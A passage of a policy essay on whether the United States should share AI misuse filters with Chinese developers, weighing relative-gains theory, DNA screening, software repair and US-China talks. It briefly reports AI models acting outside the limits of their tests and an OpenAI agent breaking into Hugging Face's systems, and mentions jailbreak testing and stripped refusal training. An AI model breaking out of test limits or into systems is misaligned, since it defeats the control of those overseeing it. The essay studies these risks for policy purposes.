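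The two countries do not owe her the same thing, however. Z.ai would have helped cause the harm, while the United States would only have failed to prevent it, and people usually consider the duty not to harm others stronger than the duty to help them. Still, a duty to help is hard to dismiss when helping takes little effort and few others can do it. Anthropic has already built its filter, so the main drawback of sharing it would be the risk to American security. The case for a duty to share therefore depends on how large that risk is and how much risk a government should accept for the sake of foreigners.

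Qi points out that many developing countries are especially exposed to cybercrime and weaknesses in their infrastructure, and lack the regulators and police to respond. But people in these countries also use Chinese models, often because they are cheap, and Qi warns that broad restrictions could hold back these countries' economies. When a filter wrongly blocks a vaccine researcher, it may do more damage in Senegal than in Boston, where the researcher has more colleagues to ask. These countries therefore benefit from safeguards that are accurate as well as strong.

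Other countries also matter politically, because the United States and China cannot reduce the danger alone. Singer (2026), writing separately for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of better physical security at biological laboratories, which every country would have to put in place. Governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher led, also calls for developing countries to be represented and favours a system centred on the United Nations.

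A government that cared only about Americans could still accept the argument for sharing, because sharing would protect them, and any benefit to people in the rival state would be incidental. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a country that leads in a technology may share it without getting anything in return, if sharing is technically feasible and serves its own interests. The Singapore Consensus adds the commercial concern that a few high-profile incidents anywhere could cause enough unease to keep everyone from enjoying the benefits of AI.

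Self-interest supports less sharing than concern for everyone would, because some attacks mainly harm one region. Goldsmith worries that AI could help someone develop a weapon against crops or livestock and devastate a region's food supply. An attack on maize in southern Africa could cause a famine there and barely affect Americans. The United States would have a strong reason to share a safeguard against such an attack if it valued African lives, but little reason if it acted purely from self-interest.

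### The same argument from Beijing

The premises also hold with the countries reversed. A criminal in Manila can use an American model to attack a bank in Shanghai, and people in China have no more control over Anthropic than people in Chicago have over Z.ai. American companies also release open-weight models, including gpt-oss and Gemma 4. Their closed models have better safeguards than most Chinese models but are also more capable, so an attacker who gets past them may gain more.

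This danger is already real. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Imran Khalid, 2026) recalls that a group with suspected links to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that Anthropic has also documented misuse of its models that could support work on biological weapons, and that the company's filters did not stop all of it.

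Chinese officials may worry even more about American models that escape human control. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing trusts itself to manage Chinese companies and sees the greatest danger in an American company releasing a model too hastily. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that several American models, and one from China's Moonshot, acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026. These incidents make it hard for Washington to present weak safeguards as a purely Chinese problem, though they did not involve misuse.

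Before talks between the United States and China in September 2026, China's state broadcaster said that Washington should show that any rules would bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress replies that American models already face tighter restrictions in the United States than Chinese models do, because the US government's review of new models exempts Chinese open-weight models.

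If the argument creates a duty to share safeguards, that duty applies to both countries, and each has a more basic duty to guard its own models. The United States could hardly justify sending Z.ai a filter while an American company released an equally dangerous model without one. And if a Chinese laboratory found a better way to protect open-weight models, China would have the same reasons to share it. Some help has already come from China. Xiao reports that an open model from Z.ai helped to contain an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

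## The case for protecting people by other means

Someone can accept that weak safeguards abroad endanger Americans and still think sharing safeguards is a poor remedy. Z.ai might never use an American filter, and anyone who downloads a Chinese model can run it without one. A government might therefore do better to work on what it controls, such as its own market, computer networks and suppliers of synthetic DNA. Where it needs Beijing's help, it could ask for common rules and early warnings instead of handing over techniques.

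### Restricting Chinese models at home

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* contains a detailed plan for the American market. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote it in response to Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from Moonshot. The plan begins with prompt public testing. CAISI once tested a DeepSeek model within a week, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months. With Kimi K3, American and British testers showed they could publish a joint assessment within days.

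The government would then use such tests to write standards for a trustworthy model. The standards would cover how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, whether it contains backdoors, and how closely it follows Communist Party ideology. They would be voluntary, but cloud companies and large customers could adopt them, and the government could later write them into its own contracts. The author estimates that the testing would cost $60 million a year. The Commerce Department could also forbid American companies to host certain Chinese models or to pass requests on to Chinese services.

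The department has used this power before, in two ways. In 2024 it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, regardless of how well the software worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it banned a whole category of technology for internet-connected cars if the supplier was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. One proposal is that test results could help decide which AI models a rule of the second type would cover.

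The wording of the department's rule would affect Chinese safeguards. If Moonshot could keep its American customers by resisting jailbreaks better, it would have a reason to pay for a good filter. A gift of American technology would not give it that reason, and a rule that excluded Moonshot for being Chinese would remove it. The ideology test might remove it too, because Beijing requires Chinese models to respect the party's line and a developer cannot choose to stop complying.

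Most of the plan protects Americans who use Chinese models, by reducing the risk of spying, propaganda and insecure code. It does much less for the victims of misuse. Just Security concedes that a ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. An American ban also would not bind the group in Europe that wants to start an epidemic, or a criminal gang that pays a Chinese company for its AI agents.

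The plan also includes slowing Chinese developers down, through tighter controls on chips and sanctions on companies that train their models on American models' answers. This could reduce the danger in every country, since weaker models give attackers less help. Beijing would resent this part of the plan most.

### Repairing defences during the lead

Closed models usually gain a dangerous ability some months before open-weight models do. UK AISI measures this gap for cyberattacks and treats it as time for defenders to prepare.

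Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it announced that a model called Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. The company kept Mythos from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

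Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software in January, the manufacturer releases a fix in March, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in August. A hospital that installs the fix within five months is safe from attackers who use the open model to find that flaw. A hospital that takes a year is exposed from August until the following March. If the open model appeared later, more hospitals would have installed the fix by then. The United States therefore has a defensive reason to preserve its lead as well as a competitive one.

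However, repairs take time. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, noted that most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unrepaired or too recent for Anthropic to publish. A software company can distribute a repair worldwide overnight, but biological defences take longer. Scientists need months to develop and produce a vaccine, and replacing the ventilation in a city's schools and offices would take years.

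Good safeguards can also hinder defenders. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to use closed American models against the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used a Chinese open model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Companies can avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, but then they have to decide whom to trust. Anthropic admitted no Chinese institutions to Project Glasswing and refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. Chinese hospitals still benefit when the project repairs software that the whole world uses, but not when the flaw is in software that only China uses.

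### Safety work in parallel

Sheehan thinks that binding agreements between the United States and China are probably impossible for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer because it considered this essential to its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would still be useful, because a government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will tend to assume there are none. American officials would not have to rely on Chinese promises, because in a long technical conversation they can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about a danger.

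A state's self-interest could protect more people than a company's. Take the imaginary developer that skipped a $6 million filter because it would bear only $3 million of a $100 million harm. If other people in China would bear another $20 million, Beijing would have good reason to require the filter purely for China's sake, and foreigners would escape the remaining $77 million. But if the rest of China stood to lose only $1 million, Beijing would have no selfish reason to act. Parallel safety therefore works best for dangers that also threaten China, such as a contagious disease, and worst for attacks on foreigners alone.

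China has the means to impose such a rule, since developers there must already register their models and have them tested. It is less clear how much safety work Chinese companies do now. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of the ten leading developers had published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year.

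Parallel safety still allows some sharing. Sheehan proposes that the two countries warn each other about new threats and carefully share methods of testing whether AI systems have dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the same framework and would also let the two sides discuss ways to reduce the risks. Neither side would ask for anything in return. The precedent they use is a 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country had its own reasons for the policy, and the leaders only had to negotiate how and when to announce it.

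### Common rules and warnings

Bucknall and colleagues and RAND both see more promise in cooperation that reveals little about how either side builds its AI. The two countries could agree on protocols, such as the procedures developers follow before releasing a model. They could also agree on thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. One threshold might be the ability to guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. A developer whose model reached it would need a working filter before release, but could build the filter however it liked.

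Such rules are only useful if each side can check that the other follows them. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts would probably refuse to let Americans inspect a model's weights, training data or code. Misuse safeguards partly avoid this problem because an American tester can send harmful requests to a Chinese service and count how many it answers, much as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, without inspecting the model itself. Outsiders cannot test private versions of a model this way. Rules also don't help if a developer lacks the expertise to follow them.

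Incident reports let companies warn one another about attacks. If an American company caught a gang hiding an attack in thousands of small coding tasks, it could warn Chinese companies, which could search their own records for the same pattern and close the accounts they found. The warning would be most useful if it described exactly how the company had recognised the gang, but that would come close to sharing an account-monitoring technique. Incident reports also come too late for the earliest victims, and a company or government may prefer to hide an embarrassing failure.

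American companies have asked for more ambitious measures. Roytburg reports that at the Security Council in September, Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check that the others were keeping their commitments and set up a worldwide alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for rapid sharing of incident reports.

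### Checking orders for DNA

Some ways of making a dangerous pathogen require synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. A company can compare each order with the DNA of known pathogens. If it finds a match, it can ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and refuse the order if the answers are unconvincing.

DNA screening works whichever AI model the customer used. The group in Europe removed the refusal training from its Chinese model, but it could not remove a DNA company's check on orders. RAND's August 2026 study supports using screening against lone attackers. Screening also avoids the relative-gains objection almost entirely, because learning to check orders better does not help a Chinese company advance in AI.

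The main weakness of checking DNA orders is that an attacker can look for a supplier that does not do it. The United States can regulate its own suppliers, but it needs other countries to regulate theirs, which is one reason Goldsmith wants the two powers to agree on standards for screening laboratory work. Attackers may also split an order among several suppliers, alter the DNA so that it no longer resembles a known pathogen, or obtain the organism another way. Checking orders also does not protect against cyberattacks.

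### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Several of these proposals depend on the two governments talking to each other, which they have done only occasionally. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the meeting as a discussion of military uses, but according to Geopolitechs, the Americans concentrated on misuse, including by China. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years.

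Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be a dialogue between the governments. Bessent's proposal is related to misuse safeguards, but those are meant to prevent harm even when anyone may use the model. It is also impossible to keep open-weight models, which most Chinese developers release, away from particular users.

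The next proposal was narrower. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and suggested that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that affected national security. He left chip controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump seemed less keen. Later that week, on the morning of his meeting with Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

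The two leaders nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's "risks and benefits". The wording from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) does not mention misuse or define an incident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

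On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could include methods of testing filters, although Bessent did not say it would.

Trump and Xi met again nine days later, in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi also asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the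 two leaders agreed on some basic guardrails.

Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work.

None of these meetings produced a public commitment to share or adopt a misuse safeguard. The incident channel could carry a warning about terrorists using a Chinese model, but neither government has promised to use it that way.

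### Beijing's suspicion of American motives

Chinese officials have reasons of their own to be wary of such talks. Thorbecke writes that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. That month Amodei published an essay that called for cooperating with China on slowing AI down, but also for keeping the best chips from China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

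The author of the Geopolitechs article has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries and describes several Chinese worries:

- Some Chinese observers think that Washington asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.
- Others fear that joint tests would let American intelligence agencies study Chinese models and the data behind them.
- Many doubt that an American promise would survive a change of government, and some expect a future Washington to use China's concessions as evidence against it.
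- A deal between the two powers alone could also weaken Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries.

These suspicions have some basis. McGuire supports talks on safety but also wants a much longer American lead. The Just Security article presents safety tests and measures to hold back Chinese developers as parts of one policy. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, as saying that refusing to talk would deprive Americans of the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. A Chinese official who read this might reasonably wonder whether an American engineer helping to install a filter was also looking for vulnerabilities.

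None of this proves that the American concern about safety is a pretext. Someone who sincerely feared that Chinese models would help terrorists would have reason both to slow their development and to see them better guarded. But the two aims are hard to pursue at once. If Washington banned Moonshot's models the same week it offered the company a filter, Beijing would probably see the offer as part of the same campaign. This is why MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep safety talks separate from chip controls, and why Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety only in exchange for chips.

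Other countries share some of the suspicion. According to Roytburg, Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny countries technology. Pakistan belongs to an organisation for AI cooperation that China founded in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

Sharing a safeguard with China might provoke less suspicion than demanding that it accept a rule, since China would not have to give anything up. The safeguard would have to be something Chinese engineers could inspect, such as a set of training examples, rather than a sealed program.

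### Substitutes and complements

Whether these remedies could replace sharing depends on the attack. The table applies each remedy to the group in Europe, which runs a downloaded Chinese model, and to the criminal gang, which attacks hospitals through a Chinese AI service.

| Remedy | Effect on the group in Europe | Effect on the criminal gang |
|---|---|---|
| American restrictions on Chinese models | None | None, unless the gang uses an American host |
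| Repairing defences during the lead | Small, because biological defences take years | Large for hospitals that install the repairs |
| China acting for its own reasons | Large only if developers filter the training data or keep the weights private | Large, if Beijing insists on good filters |
| Common rules and incident reports | Small, unless the rules cover open-weight models | Moderate, because warnings help developers find and close accounts |
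| Checking DNA orders | Large, if the group has to order DNA | None |
| Giving the developer an American misuse filter | None | Large, if the filter covers cyberattacks and the developer runs it |

Against the group in Europe, checking DNA orders is clearly better than sharing a filter, because the group would never encounter the filter. Sharing a method of data filtering might help, but only with models not yet trained. Software repairs and a shared filter would work well together against the gang. The repairs would also protect hospitals from gangs that use other models, and the filter would protect hospitals that had not yet installed the repairs.

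Many of those hospitals are in poor countries. The hospital in Zambia may get a free software repair but have nobody to install it, or it may depend on old equipment that the manufacturer no longer repairs. Project Glasswing reaches 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. American restrictions on Chinese models would not help Zambia. A good filter on the Chinese service would protect the hospital for free, which is a real advantage over defences that each victim has to pay for. Rich countries could narrow this gap by paying for repairs and technicians abroad, and unlike a shared filter, that help would not depend on a Chinese company's decisions.

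Common rules complement sharing most directly, because they give developers a reason to run a filter, and a shared filter makes the rules easier to obey. Restrictions at home are harder to combine with sharing, especially if they exclude Chinese companies regardless of their safeguards. Moonshot would have more reason to accept American help if it could escape a ban by improving its safeguards than if the ban were permanent.

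## When avoided harm outweighs a rival's gain

Restrictions, software repairs and DNA checks would leave some people exposed, including patients at the hospital in Zambia. The United States would still have to decide whether the harm a shared safeguard prevents outweighs the advantage it gives China. The theory of relative gains includes a formula for weighing a state's own benefit against a rival's.

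### Grieco's formula

Grieco turned his argument about relative position into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes and criticises. In simpler letters, it is:

U = V − k(W − V)

A state gains V from a deal and the other side gains W. U is how attractive the deal is to the state after accounting for the gap between V and W. The number k is how much the state cares about relative position. At k = 0, the state considers only its own gain. At k = 2, each dollar the other side gains beyond the state's own gain bothers the state twice as much as it values a dollar for itself. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

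Lieshout tried the formula on a deal that would bring a state 25 units and its partner 60. Grieco's written argument implies that the state should refuse, because its partner gains more. But if k is 0.7, U = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should accept. Lieshout considers this a flaw, since Grieco meant k to make cooperation harder. It could also be a strength, because the formula allows for a government that dislikes a rival's larger gain, but not enough to give up its own benefit.

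Lieshout's other criticism, which matters more for safeguards, is that Grieco compared the two sides' gains with each other but not with what would happen without a deal. Lieshout points out that a state facing certain destruction by a common enemy would join an alliance even if its ally gained far more. Likewise, if the United States refuses to share a safeguard, the poorly guarded model stays on the market. V and W should therefore measure how much better off each side would be if the United States shared the safeguard than if it withheld it.

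Lieshout instead proposed a weighted average of the state's own gain and the gap. For a single decision, it gives the same answers as Grieco's formula. Setting k at 2, for example, is the same as giving the gap two-thirds of the weight. Lieshout also explains why some states care more about the gap than others. A state that is much stronger than its partner can ignore small changes, while two states of similar strength tend to see any gain by the other as a threat, especially if neither can predict what the other will do.

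This suggests that k is fairly high for the United States and China, if McGuire is right that American AI is only about eight months ahead. It also suggests that a larger American lead would make sharing easier to accept.

### Adding the harm that sharing prevents

To apply the formula to misuse safeguards, V and W have to include the attacks that a safeguard would prevent:

V = qH − C

W = G + qR

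H is the expected yearly harm to Americans from misuse of the rival's models, and R is the expected yearly harm to people in the rival state. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance each year of an epidemic that cost the United States $1 trillion would add $10 billion to H.

The share of this harm that sharing would prevent is q. It could be negative if a borrowed filter led Alibaba to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

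C is what the United States loses by sharing. It includes engineers' time, American companies' lost sales, and any damage to American defences if attackers practise on a copy of the filter. G is the rival's commercial gain, such as income from hospitals that would not otherwise have bought its model.

Sharing pays when U is above zero. Multiplying out the formula gives (1 + k)V − kW, so sharing pays when:

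V > kW / (1 + k)

The American gain must exceed k/(1 + k) of China's gain for sharing to be worthwhile. That fraction is one-third when k is 0.5 and two-thirds when k is 2. It approaches 1 as k grows without limit, so even a state that cared only about its relative position would share whenever it gained more than its rival. The relative-gains objection therefore raises the benefit a safeguard must bring, but it does not justify withholding every safeguard.

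Replacing V and W with their parts gives the largest commercial gain that the United States should tolerate:

G < (1 + k)(qH − C) / k − qR

### A worked example

Suppose that misuse of Chinese models can be expected to cost Americans $10 billion a year and people in China $6 billion. Sharing a filter would prevent a fifth of this harm and would cost the United States $0.2 billion a year. In the formula's terms, H = 10, R = 6, q = 0.2 and C = 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.)

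The filter would save Americans $2 billion, so V is $1.8 billion after subtracting the cost of sharing. It would save people in China $1.2 billion, so W is G + $1.2 billion. At k = 2, sharing is worthwhile for the United States if G is below $1.5 billion (3 × 1.8 / 2 − 1.2). At k = 0.5, the limit rises to $4.2 billion because the United States minds China's gain less. As k grows indefinitely, the limit falls towards $0.6 billion.

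The result depends heavily on q. If sharing prevented only 2% of the harm, it would save Americans $0.2 billion, exactly what it cost them, so V would be zero. A state that cared even slightly about its relative position would then refuse to share, because China would still avoid some harm. If q is 0.1, half the original figure, the limit at k = 2 falls from $1.5 billion to $0.6 billion. It falls by more than half because the cost of sharing stays the same.

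The example also assumes that Z.ai's new income does not come from American companies. Some goods are fixed in amount, so one side can gain only what the other gives up. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border. The agreement confirmed a line that China had largely imposed, so even if goodwill followed, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted.

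A hospital that will buy only one AI model is a similar case. If every dollar of G came out of American companies' profits, C would rise by the same amount, and the limit at k = 2 would fall from $1.5 billion to $0.6 billion. If Z.ai's new customers would otherwise have used no AI, the limit would stay at $1.5 billion.

A very low G helps the case for sharing, but it can come with a low q. If the filter refused so many harmless requests that it drove customers away, G would be negative and the United States would have little to fear from Z.ai's sales. But Z.ai would have no commercial reason to run the filter, and unless Beijing required it to, q would probably be close to zero.

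Governments may not weigh expected harm as calmly as the formula assumes. Lieshout notes that states are usually cautious when they stand to gain but willing to gamble when they stand to lose. The loss from sharing is certain and comes soon, while the epidemic may never happen. A government that behaved this way might prefer to risk the epidemic, even when sharing was better on average.

### Harm that the rival avoids

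Surprisingly, the formula makes sharing less attractive to the United States when misuse would do more harm in China. Suppose misuse would cost people in China $9 billion a year instead of $6 billion. The filter would prevent more harm in total, at no extra cost to Americans. Yet at k = 2 the limit on G falls from $1.5 billion to $0.9 billion, because the extra lives and money saved in China count as a gain for the rival.

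If the expected harm in China were above $15 billion, sharing the filter would never be worthwhile at k = 2, even if the filter were free and earned Z.ai nothing. A better filter would make sharing even less worthwhile, because each extra attack it prevented would benefit China more than the United States was willing to accept.

A government that judges everything by its position relative to a rival has something to gain when an epidemic weakens that rival by taking workers, income and hospitals. Such a government would treat the deaths of Chinese civilians as partly good news. Most people would rightly reject that reasoning, because the lives of people in Shanghai matter as much as those of people in Chicago.

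Counting all the harm China avoids as a gain for China is also a poor reading of the theory. Grieco worried about partners that might become threats, and saving a schoolteacher in Chengdu from an epidemic adds almost nothing to China's ability to threaten others. The United States could therefore count only the part of that gain that would make China more dangerous. If that part were zero, the limit at k = 2 would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion.

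A government could also count harm avoided in China as a benefit in itself. If it added the avoided harm to V at full value, while still treating it as a gain for the rival, the limit at k = 2 would be $3.3 billion.

### Counting people in third countries

The trader in Malawi appears nowhere in the formula so far. Let T be the expected harm to third parties and w the value that the United States gives to preventing a dollar of that harm, compared with a dollar of harm to Americans. The sharing state's payoff then becomes:

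V = q(H + wT) − C

Suppose T is $20 billion. If the United States valued third parties a tenth as much as its own people, V would rise from 1.8 to 2.2. If it valued them equally, V would be 5.8. The table shows how this and the other changes affect the limit on G.

| Case | Limit on G at k = 0.5 | Limit at k = 2 | Limit as k grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $4.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
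| Expected harm in China is $9 billion | $3.6 billion | $0.9 billion | Never pays |
| Harm avoided in China does not count as a rival's gain | $5.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Third parties count for a tenth | $5.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third parties count fully | $16.2 billion | $7.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Sharing prevents only 2% of harm | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
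| Sharing prevents only 2%, and third parties count fully | $1.1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion |

Concern for third parties can therefore justify sharing even a weak safeguard, which self-interest alone would not.

But the table may overstate the effect. Because V is also part of the comparison with China, the formula treats the safety of people in Malawi as if it made the United States stronger. A stricter method would compare the two rivals first and then add the safety of third parties separately. At k = 2, with third parties counting fully, the limit would be $3.5 billion instead of $7.5 billion, which is still more than twice the original limit.

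Measuring harm in dollars has the opposite fault. An epidemic that kept a thousand traders in Malawi from working would cost far less in lost income than one that did the same to a thousand bus drivers in Chicago. A government that valued people equally would have to count deaths and illness directly, or give more weight to each dollar a poor person loses.

### More than two states

Grieco's formula compares a state with one partner at a time. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern for relative gains is a much weaker barrier to cooperation when there are more than two competitors. If only two states compete and each cares only about coming out ahead, one's gain is always the other's loss. With several competitors, two states that make a deal can both move ahead of the rest, so each can benefit even if its partner gains slightly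 more.

Suppose the United States worried equally about China and one other rival, and compared itself with the average of the two. If the filter did nothing for the other rival, the limit on G at k = 2 would rise from $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion, because only half of China's gain would count. But preventing an epidemic would also protect the other rival. If that rival also avoided $1.2 billion of harm, the limit would be $3 billion.

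Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. Sharing a filter need not create this dilemma. In the worked example, the United States gains $1.8 billion by sharing, whether or not China gives anything in return. Concern for relative position can still reverse the decision, but only if it outweighs that gain.

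Other scholars have challenged Snidal's result about the number of states. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that the result did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003) later argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the result rests on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions.

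A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, reports that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods when many states are involved and care about both their own gains and their gains relative to others. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, as protection from an epidemic does. The evidence is thin, since the summary relies on its author's master's dissertation, but it is a reason to check whether Snidal's conclusions hold for safeguards against misuse before applying them.

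Even if Snidal is right, his result gives limited reason to discount relative gains in AI. He accepts that they may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate, and the United States and China are well ahead of other states in AI. Concern about relative gains could remain strong between these two, though it would fade among ten equal competitors.

### When a rival's gain becomes a threat

In 1991 Robert Powell, another political scientist, asked when states that want only to do well themselves would still fear a rival's relative gain. His answer depends on how much states would lose by fighting. If they would lose little, a state that gains from a deal may use its new strength to attack. The other state can accept the deal if war would be too damaging to be worthwhile, because the extra strength is then of little use for conquest.

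Suppose that two states each hold half of a territory worth 100, and each would have an even chance of winning all of it in a war. A trade deal would raise one state's chance to 55%. Attacking would then bring that state an average of 55, minus the cost of the war. If the war cost it 3, it would expect 52, which is better than the 50 it already has, so its neighbour should refuse the deal. If the war cost it 20, it would expect only 35 and would keep the peace. (These numbers are also invented.)

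On this view, k depends more on a state's circumstances than on its character. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each could lose far more than it could gain from a war between them. A biology filter also doesn't make an army more likely to win. Powell's reasoning therefore suggests a low k for misuse safeguards and a higher one for techniques that would make military AI more reliable.

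Grieco called Powell's model constructive in their 1993 exchange, but thought it left out other important reasons for caring about relative gains. Fearon (2018) gives one in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. In his model, weapons affect how states settle disputes even when nobody attacks. For example, a stronger China might get its way over a shipping route because other countries know how much damage a fight would do to them. Its gains could then hurt the United States without a war.

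A filter would have this effect only if Z.ai earned more money from it and the company or Beijing then used some of that money to build better weapons or more powerful models. Some of the extra money would go to shareholders, staff and ordinary public spending instead. The United States should therefore worry less about a dollar of commercial gain than about a dollar's worth of direct military help, although Grieco's formula applies the same k to both.

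### The weakest link

In the formula, q is a single number, but how much harm a safeguard prevents depends on which other models an attacker can use. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem in 1983, using an imaginary low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the height of that stretch determines how safe the whole island is. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good.

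Residents of the island have a selfish reason to help the neighbour with the lowest wall, because raising their own walls would achieve nothing. The case for sharing safeguards rests on the same reasoning. But raising the lowest wall helps only until it is level with the next lowest. If the lowest is one metre high and the next is a metre and a half, raising the first to three metres adds only half a metre of protection.

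An AI model is of little use to attackers if it lacks dangerous knowledge or if its safeguards hold, so they look for the most capable model that is poorly guarded. Suppose the best such model succeeds on 32% of the tasks in a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in software, and the next best succeeds on 24%. If perfect safeguards made the first model useless to attackers, they would switch to the second, and their success rate would fall by a quarter. Guarding only the second model would achieve nothing, because they would keep using the first.

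If the score falls by a quarter, q is not necessarily 0.25. If the hospital in Ohio has an easily exploited flaw, the gang may still break in using the second model. If the attack requires a skill that only the first model has, the attack will fail. Some attackers may be slow to switch because they have already paid for an account or built their tools around one model.

Earlier releases can limit the benefit of new safeguards. If the first developer's previous model scored 28% and people had already downloaded it, perfect safeguards on the new model would lower the attackers' score only from 32% to 28%, a reduction of one eighth. If the new model were open-weight, copies without the safeguards would remain available, and the score might not fall at all.

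Shared safeguards may therefore do more good on future models than on current ones. Suppose the next generation of Chinese models would score 50%. If developers guarded them all well and kept the weights private, attackers would have only the old models, which score 32%. Those models would be just as dangerous as before, but attackers would not become more capable.

Weakest-link protection also means the United States should weigh the costs and benefits of offers to several companies together. Giving a filter to Z.ai alone might prevent 2% of the harm, while giving it to Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba might prevent 20%. In the original example, the first offer is never worthwhile. The second is worthwhile at k = 2 if the three companies' combined commercial gain is below $1.5 billion and the cost to the United States does not rise. Judging each company separately could therefore lead Washington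 to reject an agreement that would benefit it. But the agreement would be worth much less if one company took the filter and never switched it on.

Whether sharing is worthwhile in practice depends mainly on four quantities: the harm Americans can expect from misuse of the rival's models (H), the fraction of that harm that sharing would prevent (q), the rival's commercial gain (G) and the cost to the United States (C). Evidence can narrow the range for each, but it cannot determine k, which depends on how dangerous Americans expect a stronger China to be.

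## How much misuse rivals' models now permit

The harm Americans can expect from misuse of Chinese models (H) depends on what the models can do, how often they refuse, and how many people try to misuse them. Government testers have measured the models' abilities and refusals. Evidence about the attackers comes from real incidents, which became more serious in the autumn of 2026.

### What GLM-5.2 refuses

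In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI gave GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model from the opening case, 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each openly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added well-known jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. Some earlier Chinese models did much worse. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and scams.

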